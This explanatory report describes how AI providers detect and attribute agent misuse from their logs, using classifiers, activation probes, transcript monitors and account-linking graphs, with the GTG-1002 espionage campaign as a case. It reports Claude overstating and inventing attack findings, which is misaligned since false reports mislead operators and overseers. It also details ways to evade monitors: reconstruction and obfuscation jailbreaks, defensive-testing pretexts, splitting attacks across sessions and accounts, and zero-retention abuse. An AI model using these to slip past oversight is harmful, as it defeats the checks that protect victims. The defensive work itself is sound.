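# How AI developers detect and attribute malicious use of autonomous agents from their own logs

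## What a provider's logs show and what they leave out

The most capable AI models run in data centres, and people reach them over the internet. A customer's software sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API) and receives text back. The provider is the company that hosts the model and logs these calls. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) host the models they develop, while some companies only host models developed by others.

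A model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, so that it reads input, calls tools such as a command line or a web browser, and acts on the results. Some people direct agents to break into networks, defraud victims or collect private data in bulk. An agent's operator, the person or group directing it, controls nearly everything about it except the model. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Owns This Agent?* that even sophisticated malicious operators often rent a hosted model, because running their own takes money and engineering effort and an API gives immediate access to the strongest models. When they rent one, each step of the agent's work passes through the provider's systems under some account.

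Public knowledge of these logs comes mostly from the providers' own threat reports. OpenAI began publishing them in early 2024, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) looks back on two years of them. Google published an analysis in January 2025, and that November Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), covers a single operation in which a group used Claude against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic labels the group GTG-1002 and judges it to be Chinese and state-sponsored. Google published four editions of its tracker in 2026. The May edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), combined data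 from Gemini with findings from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The 16 November edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described attackers moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, collects operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found and says they are not typical, so they are good evidence of what a log can reveal but not of how often misuse occurs or how much of it the provider misses.

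### How an agent works, step by step

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or connect to another machine itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains how the customer's software carries out such actions for it. The software sends the model a request containing the task and a list of tools, with the input format for each. The model replies with either an answer or a structured request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to everything that came before, and sends it all back as a new request. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, refuses, or reaches a length limit.

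Suppose an operator has gained a foothold in a company's network and wants an agent to find more machines to log in to. The first request contains standing instructions ("you are a security tester working with the client's permission"), a description of one tool (a command line), and the task of finding machines that accept remote logins. The provider receives all of this, as well as the model's reply, which is a request to run a network scan over a range of addresses.

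The operator's computer now runs the scan, and the traffic goes straight to the company's network without passing through the provider. The provider receives the scan's output, a list of six machines, when the operator's software includes it in the second request. The model replies with a command that tries a stolen password on each machine. The operator's computer runs that command too, and the third request contains the results, five failures and one success.

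At this point the provider has the pretext, the addresses, the password and a line of text reporting a successful login. It has no independent evidence of whether the six machines exist, who owns them, or whether a client gave permission. A student practising in a home lab could produce the same three requests.

Real requests carry incidental detail about the user's computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) prints the contents of requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They include the agent's working folder and the type of command line on the user's computer, and in Bolin's example the folder's path contains Bolin's username. Codex also resends the full history with every call, so each request begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A single request from late in a session (one continuous run of an agent, under one account) therefore contains most of what happened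 earlier, unless the history grew too long and the software replaced it with a shorter substitute, a step Bolin calls compaction.

Anthropic runs web searches, web page retrieval and certain code on its own servers, so it can record those actions as well as the text about them. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves.

### The kinds of record

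In the simplified system that Chocron and colleagues analyse, the provider stores the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call. Actual providers store much more, and investigators can trust some items more than others.

Prompts and outputs are the most informative source. They can reveal a target, a language, a cover story and sometimes an employer. The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. In a case from Anthropic's September report, a researcher who was redesigning toxins wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help and described the work as part of a national research programme. The text can also look innocent. The dating-app operators ran more than 4,700 AI personas over two weeks while telling customers that the service was fully human. Their instructions to the model read like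 those of any companion or role-play product, and no single exchange exposed the deception.

Tool calls record what the agent tried to do, and the returned results record what reportedly happened. Investigators can learn from the sequence of calls and results even before they read the surrounding conversation. For example, Anthropic investigated an espionage group that was looking for flaws in network equipment. The group's sessions contained thousands of calls, often back to back, to a decompiler, a program that turns finished software back into readable code.

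Timing and volume can show how far an operation is automated. At its peak GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests, several per second, which Anthropic took as proof that no human was typing them. Anthropic also compared the amount of text going into Claude with the amount coming out. Large inputs and short outputs suggested that Claude was sifting stolen data rather than writing explanations for a person to read. Anthropic estimated, partly from this evidence, that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Such figures are good evidence of automation but weak evidence of malice, since a legitimate agent that processes a company's documents could produce the same pattern.

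Network addresses can point to a country or a hosting company, and an address that several accounts share may connect them. But the provider records the address of the last machine to forward the traffic, which may be a relay server, or proxy, rather than the user's own computer. The dating-app studio was based in China, but its traffic reached Anthropic through a proxy in the United States.

Device and client data describe the customer's equipment and software. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of July 2026 covers device and connection information. The policy excludes data that Anthropic processes for enterprise customers. Providers can also use the content of requests to identify the program that sent them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek identified users of coding tools such as Claude Code by checking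 incoming requests for particular strings, and any provider could sort its own traffic the same way.

Payment and identity details seem to be the most direct evidence of who is behind an account. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment information, but all of these are easy to fake. Anthropic found nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies on residential connections, and it attributes them to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Genuine details can also mislead. When an attacker uses a stolen API key (a secret string that links usage to an account for billing), the log shows the victim's details. And when a business builds a product on a model, the account belongs to the business. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* shows how the business can attach an identifier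 for each end user to its requests. This separates one user from another, but OpenAI can't tell who "user_123456" is until the business explains it.

Providers also create records of their own by running monitors, which are automated systems that score traffic for signs of misuse. OpenAI keeps its classifiers' outputs in the same abuse-monitoring logs as prompts and responses. Investigators can use high scores to decide where to start reading. A low score may only mean that the monitor wasn't built to detect that kind of traffic. For example, Anthropic's biological classifier let the toxin research through largely unimpeded, by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

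### What stays out of view

Chocron and colleagues point out that a provider observes only what crosses its API. The provider does not see the agent's external actions, runtime or tools, or any processing the operator's software does before sending data to the model. That software can rename a target or rewrite a web page, and the log will then hold the altered version.

A provider's logs often lack the overall plan of an attack. The operators of GTG-1002 built an orchestrator, software that splits an objective into tasks and hands them to one or more agents. Claude did some of the splitting, so part of the plan passed through Anthropic's systems. But the surrounding framework kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. Each task looked legitimate on its own.

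The real-world effect is even harder to judge. Claude frequently overstated its findings during the GTG-1002 attacks and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so a log entry that reports success needs to be checked. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among roughly thirty targets. Anthropic says it loses visibility into influence operations, which spread deceptive political content, once they go live, and it uses open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting to learn what happened next. Operators may also divide the work among providers, as OpenAI has observed. In the dating-app scheme, Claude held the conversations, a second model suggested replies to hired workers, and a third produced profile pictures, so no single company's logs covered the whole scheme.

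Contracts can keep even the text that crosses the API out of a provider's logs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their prompts and responses left out. OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing information separately, as system data. A monitor can in principle still score each request as the model processes it, and if an agent sends its full history every time, the monitor sees most of the session at once. But the provider can't go back and read the text after a victim complains or a related account comes to light. Anthropic lists abuse of zero-retention terms among the ways state-linked biology researchers evaded its controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that both providers are now trying to narrow this gap, Anthropic by requiring 30 days'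 retention for its strongest models and OpenAI with a technical alternative.

Access through a cloud company can have a similar effect. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock, and AWS's *Data retention* states that it does not share customers' prompts or outputs with those developers. AWS looks for abuse itself, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that for this purpose it stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and, for most OpenAI models, the traffic that a classifier flags. The other Claude families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, are not listed there, even though they account for all but one of the cases in Anthropic's September report. The terms differ in Microsoft's Foundry service, where Microsoft explains that Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, though customers can also choose zero retention.

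An operator who runs a model on private hardware leaves no provider logs, and Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their tracing method. Many people instead rent downloadable models from hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, in which case the host has the records rather than the model's developer.

### Three questions and three measures

Even if the provider has the text and an investigator finds the invented login attempt, it may be hard to tell whether it was misuse, because a hired security tester would leave much the same transcript. If it was misuse, the investigator still has to work out which other sessions belong with it. The scan, the theft of files and the ransom note may have come from separate sessions under different accounts. The investigator also has to establish who is responsible, which may not be the person named on the account.

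Prompts and tool calls matter most for recognising misuse, while shared addresses, payment cards and reused instructions help to link sessions. Identifying the operator by name usually also takes evidence from outside the provider. A provider that misjudges one session may suspend an innocent customer, and one that links sessions wrongly may treat unrelated customers as a coordinated group.

Three measures describe how well a monitor recognises misuse. For example, a monitor might review 1,000 sessions, of which 10 are misuse and 990 legitimate. It flags 28, and 8 of those are misuse.

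- Recall is the share of real misuse that the monitor catches: 8 out of 10, or 80 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags: 20 out of 990, or about 2 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real misuse: 8 out of 28, or about 29 percent.

Because legitimate sessions so heavily outnumber malicious ones, a monitor that wrongly flags only one legitimate session in fifty can still produce a list on which seven entries in ten are innocent. Precision is also the easiest of the three measures to check on live traffic, since reviewers can read the flagged sessions and count how many are misuse. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the sessions the monitor missed (two in this example), and a real provider would not know that they exist. The provider can measure recall on a test set in which someone has already labelled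 the misuse, but the result applies to live traffic only as far as the test set resembles it.

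## Signs of misuse within a single agent session

Providers score a session with several monitors, which differ mainly in how much they read and what they cost to run. A text classifier is a language model trained to label prompts and replies as permitted or prohibited. A probe is a far smaller classifier that reads the activations of the agent's model, which are the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). A larger language model can also read the whole session transcript and judge what the agent is doing. OpenAI layers its protection against cyber abuse similarly, with the model's trained refusals first, then classifiers around the model, then offline detection.

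### Classifiers that read the text

Anthropic's first published system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked prompts and replies with separate classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The name refers to the written rules from which Anthropic generates training examples. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

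Attackers got past this design by exploiting the split between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden question through harmless material, for example as the return values of functions in a codebase, and tells the model to assemble and answer it. The prompt classifier finds only code. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model swap sensitive words for harmless ones, so that a reply about chemical reagents mentions only "food flavorings". The reply classifier can't decode the substitution because it has no access to the prompt. Both methods tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and to 32 percent under another.

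Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. Testers who tried to break the new system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate for the old system (13 in 695,000). The new system cost 50 percent more to run.

A cascade reduces the compute needed for screening by running a lightweight classifier on every exchange and passing only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can wrongly flag exchanges fairly often, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. Most of the remaining compute went to the first stage, because it still ran a separate language model on all traffic.

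### Probes that read activations

A probe removes most of that cost. To write a reply, a model has to compute a long list of activations for every token, and a probe reuses them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token.

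Such a probe is difficult to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, with the threshold set so that it flagged 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, only about 1.4 percent of the attempts produced a harmful answer without a flag.

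Anthropic's production system runs a probe on every exchange and sends high scorers to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This works better than combining two text classifiers because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic trialled the system alongside its existing safeguards on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

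The 0.05 percent is close to a false-positive rate because real misuse is rare. It may slightly overstate that rate, since some of the flagged exchanges were presumably misuse. The testers' result does not measure recall, because most of their 198,000 attempts were experiments by people still looking for a way in, and an attacker who has found a reliable method can use it every time. The system also looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users discuss in detail, while requests to attack a computer have much more in common with everyday programming.

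### Recognising cyberattacks

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed measurements for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for offensive hacking help. They compared the probes with ordinary Gemini models instructed to act as monitors.

The researchers set each probe's threshold mainly to protect ordinary users. They weighted a false alarm on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. The table compares the probe they selected for further work with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor.

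| Test material | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Recall** | | | |
| Short attack prompts | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 1% | 97% | 94% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 37% | 74% | 86% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | 52% | 58% | 79% |
| **False-positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
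| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Legitimate security conversations | 8% | 11% | 20% |

The simple probe does far worse on long prompts because it averages its score over every token, so a harmful passage of 200 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about 0.02 percent of the result. The selected probe instead computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which gives a short harmful passage much the same score wherever it occurs. This matters for agents, whose requests grow longer as their software resends the full history.

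The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that build up gradually. Flash missed about half as many, but it raised more false alarms on legitimate security work and cost over 10,000 times as much to run. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by combining the two. They relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the cases in between, about 8 percent, to Flash. Their error bars are wide, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

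Google used the findings when it added probes to its public Gemini services. The tests covered only what users send to the model, and the researchers did not study whether a monitor could flag an agent partway through its work. The figures are therefore better evidence about hacking requests in conversations than about long runs in which the agent chooses most of the steps.

Other providers have adopted similar designs. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and a trained classifier that examines what the probe flags. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks because these can enable widespread abuse. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation-reading classifiers to its cyber safeguards. A flag does not always lead to an immediate block. OpenAI may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to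 certain models when suspicious cyber activity in its traffic passes set thresholds.

In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cyber activity into four categories:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or removing stolen data;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which attackers and professional testers both do;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
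- benign use, such as debugging and installing security patches.

The classifiers should block the first two and let most of the rest through. Anthropic can widen a "safety margin" so that only requests that look clearly safe get through, which improves recall but blocks more legitimate work. Web scraping and fraud without malware are outside these classifiers' scope, although Anthropic covers some of this activity with separate classifiers.

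### GTG-1002 as a problem of detection

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. The case shows how an attack can get past a monitor that evaluates one exchange at a time. The attackers worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic found that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, rather than their own malware. They linked these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software.

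A human operator began each attack by entering a target. Claude then scanned the target's systems, looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code worked. In Anthropic's example, Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems.

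Database theft followed the same pattern. Claude spent two to six hours mapping the tables, extracting password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords), creating a hidden account for later access, downloading the results and sorting them by intelligence value. The operator needed five to twenty minutes to review Claude's recommendations and approve what to take.

Little of this would have looked unusual in a single exchange, since professional testers use the same tools and try the same kinds of passwords. Anthropic says the operators' cover story, that they were doing defensive testing, hid the operation long enough for the group to launch its campaign.

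Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. It does not say which monitor flagged the activity or when the group first used Claude, so outsiders cannot work out how long the operation went unnoticed. The investigation then took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed active for part of that time. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

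The agent's rapid requests and largely autonomous work were signs of automation rather than malice. Its use of the data was stronger evidence of malice. A security tester has good reason to check whether a stolen password works, but much less reason to rank a client's records by their value to an intelligence service. A monitor would have needed to follow the work for hours to see the agent do this.

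Claude also kept structured notes on each attack, listing discovered services, stolen credentials and progress. The operators used these notes to resume work after interruptions. If a new session began by loading them, its first request would have contained much of the earlier history. An investigator could learn more from one such file than from thousands of separate commands.

After the case Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began to build prototypes of systems for the early detection of autonomous attacks.

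### Which behaviour marks the most dangerous accounts

To decide what such systems should look for, a provider needs to know how dangerous users differ from the rest. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK groups techniques, such as guessing passwords, under broader tactics, such as obtaining credentials. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

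Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add their three parts instead, so someone who builds working malware with Claude's help can receive a substantial score even if investigators find no victim. The score measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

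Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks rather than to carry them out. About 69 percent used it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted a high score nearly as well.

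Technical skill and the number of techniques an account used were both weak guides to risk. Their correlations with the rest of the score were 0.28 and 0.27, so they could account for about 8 and 7 percent of the variation in scores. Whether an account used a chat window, the API or Claude Code made no measurable difference either. About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, so using an agent did little to distinguish one account from another.

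GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although Anthropic identified only 30 techniques in its activity. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The entries in MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* are mostly familiar, such as scanning, collecting files and using stolen credentials. One entry records that the group obtained access to an AI tool. None covers an agent that links these steps and chooses each one based on the results of the last. Guru and colleagues conclude that this orchestration set the operation apart, and Anthropic is now developing ways to detect it. Their conclusion rests on one case, however. Anthropic had published that case seven months before the score, so the 100 is better evidence that the score agrees with Anthropic's analysts than that it can identify dangerous users independently.

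The study has larger problems as a basis for designing a monitor. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, and the researchers had no legitimate users for comparison. They can show that lateral movement goes with a higher score among banned accounts, but not that it separates attackers from penetration testers. Testers also move through networks as part of their job, and Anthropic classes lateral movement as high-risk dual use. A monitor that looked only for lateral movement would also have missed about 94 percent of the banned accounts.

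The way Anthropic chose the accounts also limits the findings. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators noticed, and only cases with enough detail to map. It therefore omits users who avoided detection and banned users who left little to analyse.

The risk score is also partly circular because it draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers. If those classifiers react strongly to work inside a live network, accounts used for it will tend to score highly whether or not they are more dangerous. The impact part of the score may add to this effect, since anyone who moves laterally between compromised machines has already broken into at least one. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score before testing its correlation with skill, but they report no similar correction for lateral movement.

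The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. The researchers think this reflects a real shift towards work inside victims' networks, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Reading the transcript and timing the flag

An orchestrated attack becomes apparent only over many steps, which is the reason for having a larger model read the transcript. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tested this on 50 agent tasks, with each harmful goal split into steps that looked harmless. Off-the-shelf models distinguished malicious from benign intentions with up to 86 percent accuracy, but they did far worse when the sequence also included unrelated benign steps.

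Rereading a session as it grows is also expensive. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every message of a 70-message session processes 2,485 messages in total instead of 70, unless it can reuse earlier computation. A provider could save money by reading each transcript once, at the end, but by then the agent may already have sent the stolen files.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured whether monitors flag misuse at a useful moment. They assembled about 6,200 simulated transcripts and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. Most configurations were general-purpose models with different instructions, and the others were guard models, which developers train specifically to label text as safe or unsafe.

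The central idea is the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that achieves the harmful goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts an email at message 14 to trick people into giving up their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending the email. It then collects the passwords that come back and logs in. At message 67 it commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker, and the tool call at message 68 sends it. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt a session in which the agent has done nothing wrong, while a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

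A monitor counts as successful only if its first flag comes no earlier than the first harmful commitment and no later than the action that completes the goal. The researchers looked for the settings that met this condition most often while flagging no more than 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

Most earlier evaluations did not measure where in a transcript the monitor raised a flag. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on whether the high score came at message 1, 40 or 71. The table gives results with Gemma 4, an open model, as the monitor, for attacks in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests.

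| What the monitor does | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation so far and judges its intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation so far and judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

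The monitor with the highest AUC in the table had the worst timing. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often in response to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found one where the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful.

Some of these flags count as early only because of where the researchers started the scoring window. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, which the benchmark counts as too early. Starting the window four messages sooner raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. How much harm an early flag does also depends on how the provider responds. Stopping the session may cut off someone who has only done what a legitimate user might do, but if the provider only sends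 the session for closer review, an early warning could be an advantage.

A similar issue arises when the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues edited copies of harmful transcripts so that the agent refused at the point where it would have first committed to a harmful action. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. A provider investigating the operator's intent might still want to see them, since a request to steal passwords can be evidence of malice even if the agent refuses it.

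The benchmark also includes prompt injection, in which an outsider hijacks an innocent user's agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation scored an AUC of only 0.52 on these attacks. When instructed to judge the agent's latest action instead, it reached 0.99, and 95 percent of its first flags fell inside the window, which is short for these attacks, typically two messages.

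These results are probably better than a provider could achieve on live traffic. A 10 percent limit lets a monitor flag one harmless transcript in ten, while Anthropic's production classifiers for weapons information flagged one exchange in two thousand. The researchers also used the same transcripts to choose the best timing thresholds and to report the results. When they set the thresholds on separate data, the share of well-timed flags on split-up tasks fell by an average of about 12 percentage points with Gemma as the monitor.

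The transcripts are artificial, too. A single model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tool calls, and language models marked where the first harm occurred. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose the same message only 67.5 percent of the time. Each transcript also contains all the parts of a split-up task, whereas the GTG-1002 framework combined results from many sessions, so a monitor reading any one session would have had only part of the attack.

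## Linking sessions and accounts that belong to one operation

In distributed misuse, an operator can hide a harmful task by splitting it across several sessions or accounts, so that no single one reveals it. The GTG-1002 campaign is one example. A monitor that checks one session at a time has access to only one piece of the task, and many legitimate users may ask for the same piece. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because the evidence is in how the pieces fit together.

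Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured how much an attacker gains by dividing an attack among agents. They built an orchestrator that split each hacking exercise into narrow jobs and gave each one to a separate agent that did not know the overall goal. The orchestrator ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that could not solve any of the ten exercises alone. When it directed agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2 and disguised their jobs as ordinary engineering, it solved about 37 percent. An operator could run such an orchestrator on private hardware, so the provider of the stronger model would see only the separate jobs. But the gain depends on the operator's own model being weak. GLM-5, a more capable open model, solved 90 percent of the exercises alone and did no better when it delegated disguised jobs to other agents.

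Brown and colleagues then tested a monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini against this distributed attack and against one that carried out all its steps in a single session. At a modest false-positive rate, the monitor caught nearly all the single-session attacks but only about 20 percent of the distributed ones. On average, it flagged the single-session attacks while the agent was still gaining access, whereas the distributed attacks could complete essentially the whole break-in before being flagged.

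To recognise such an operation, the provider first has to link the accounts and sessions that belong to it. It can use metadata, such as how people pay for accounts and where they connect from, or compare the content of their requests. Investigators use these links to identify an activity cluster, a set of accounts or incidents they judge to be one operation, before they name who is behind it.

### Turning shared details into a graph

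Running many accounts takes money and effort, so operators tend to reuse things. They may pay for several accounts with one card, log in from one device, send their traffic through one proxy, or register a batch of similar email addresses within an hour. A provider can record these overlaps as a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins two accounts that have something in common. A group of connected points is a candidate cluster. Banks look for fraud rings similarly, by linking customers who share phone numbers, devices or addresses.

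Some overlaps are stronger evidence of a connection than others. Two accounts that use the same payment card are probably closely connected, while two that use the same network address may belong to strangers at one university. Timing can help distinguish connected accounts from unrelated ones, because strangers who share an address have no reason to keep the same schedule.

Facebook used this idea in SynchroTrap, an early system that Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. They noticed that fake and hijacked accounts often acted at about the same time. In one case, 450 accounts advertised diet pills by uploading photos from a few IP addresses over a week. The researchers suggest that the reasons are economic, because attackers control a limited number of machines for a limited time and their customers set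 deadlines, such as gaining a certain number of followers within a few days.

SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint", meaning something that the attacker cannot vary cheaply. The constraint might be the address that the action came from or the page that the account liked. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and fall within a set period, such as an hour. The system then calculates how similar two accounts are over a longer period, such as a week:

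similarity = matching actions ÷ (actions by the first account + actions by the second − matching actions)

The Jaccard similarity of two accounts runs from 0 if none of their actions match to 1 if all of them do. SynchroTrap links two accounts if their similarity exceeds a threshold, then treats each connected group above a certain size as a malicious campaign.

An AI provider could apply the same calculation to agent sessions. Suppose four accounts connect through one proxy during a week. Accounts A and B start 10 sessions each, C starts 9 and D starts 12. The provider counts two sessions as a match if they begin within an hour of each other.

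| Pair | Matching sessions | Total, counting each match once | Similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 7 | 12 | 0.58 |
| A and C | 5 | 14 | 0.36 |
| A and D | 3 | 19 | 0.16 |
| C and D | 2 | 19 | 0.11 |
| B and D | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the provider links A to B and B to C. All three accounts end up in one cluster, even though A and C are not similar enough to be linked directly. Account D stays outside the cluster, and its owner may just be another customer of the proxy service.

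This chaining lets the provider find accounts that have little direct contact with each other, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose the provider adds lines for shared payment cards, and the operator of C has paid with a card stolen from D's owner. The new line pulls the victim's account into the cluster, along with any accounts connected to it. A misleading link can also merge two unrelated groups.

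In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious Facebook accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that 99 to 100 percent of the accounts were malicious, depending on the type of action. These checks measured precision, so they don't show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. Facebook also chose cautious settings to protect ordinary users, and the campaigns were large, typically with hundreds or thousands of accounts. If an operator needed only five accounts to attack a company, those accounts would be much harder to distinguish from unrelated ones that behave alike by chance.

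Shared addresses need care because they can link unrelated users. On one day, a few addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users, many of whom must have logged in within the same hour. An attacker can also weaken the signal by using more addresses or spreading the work over more time, although both raise the cost of the campaign.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) covers three Chinese AI companies that used Claude for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Together they exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts, and concluded that DeepSeek was spreading its workload among them.

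Records of earlier cases can also help link accounts. Someone drafted a grant application for poxvirus research through an account with a randomly generated email address. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies that an account farm had used before Anthropic banned the farm. A provider that deletes its records of banned accounts would be unable to make this kind of connection.

### Accounts that take turns

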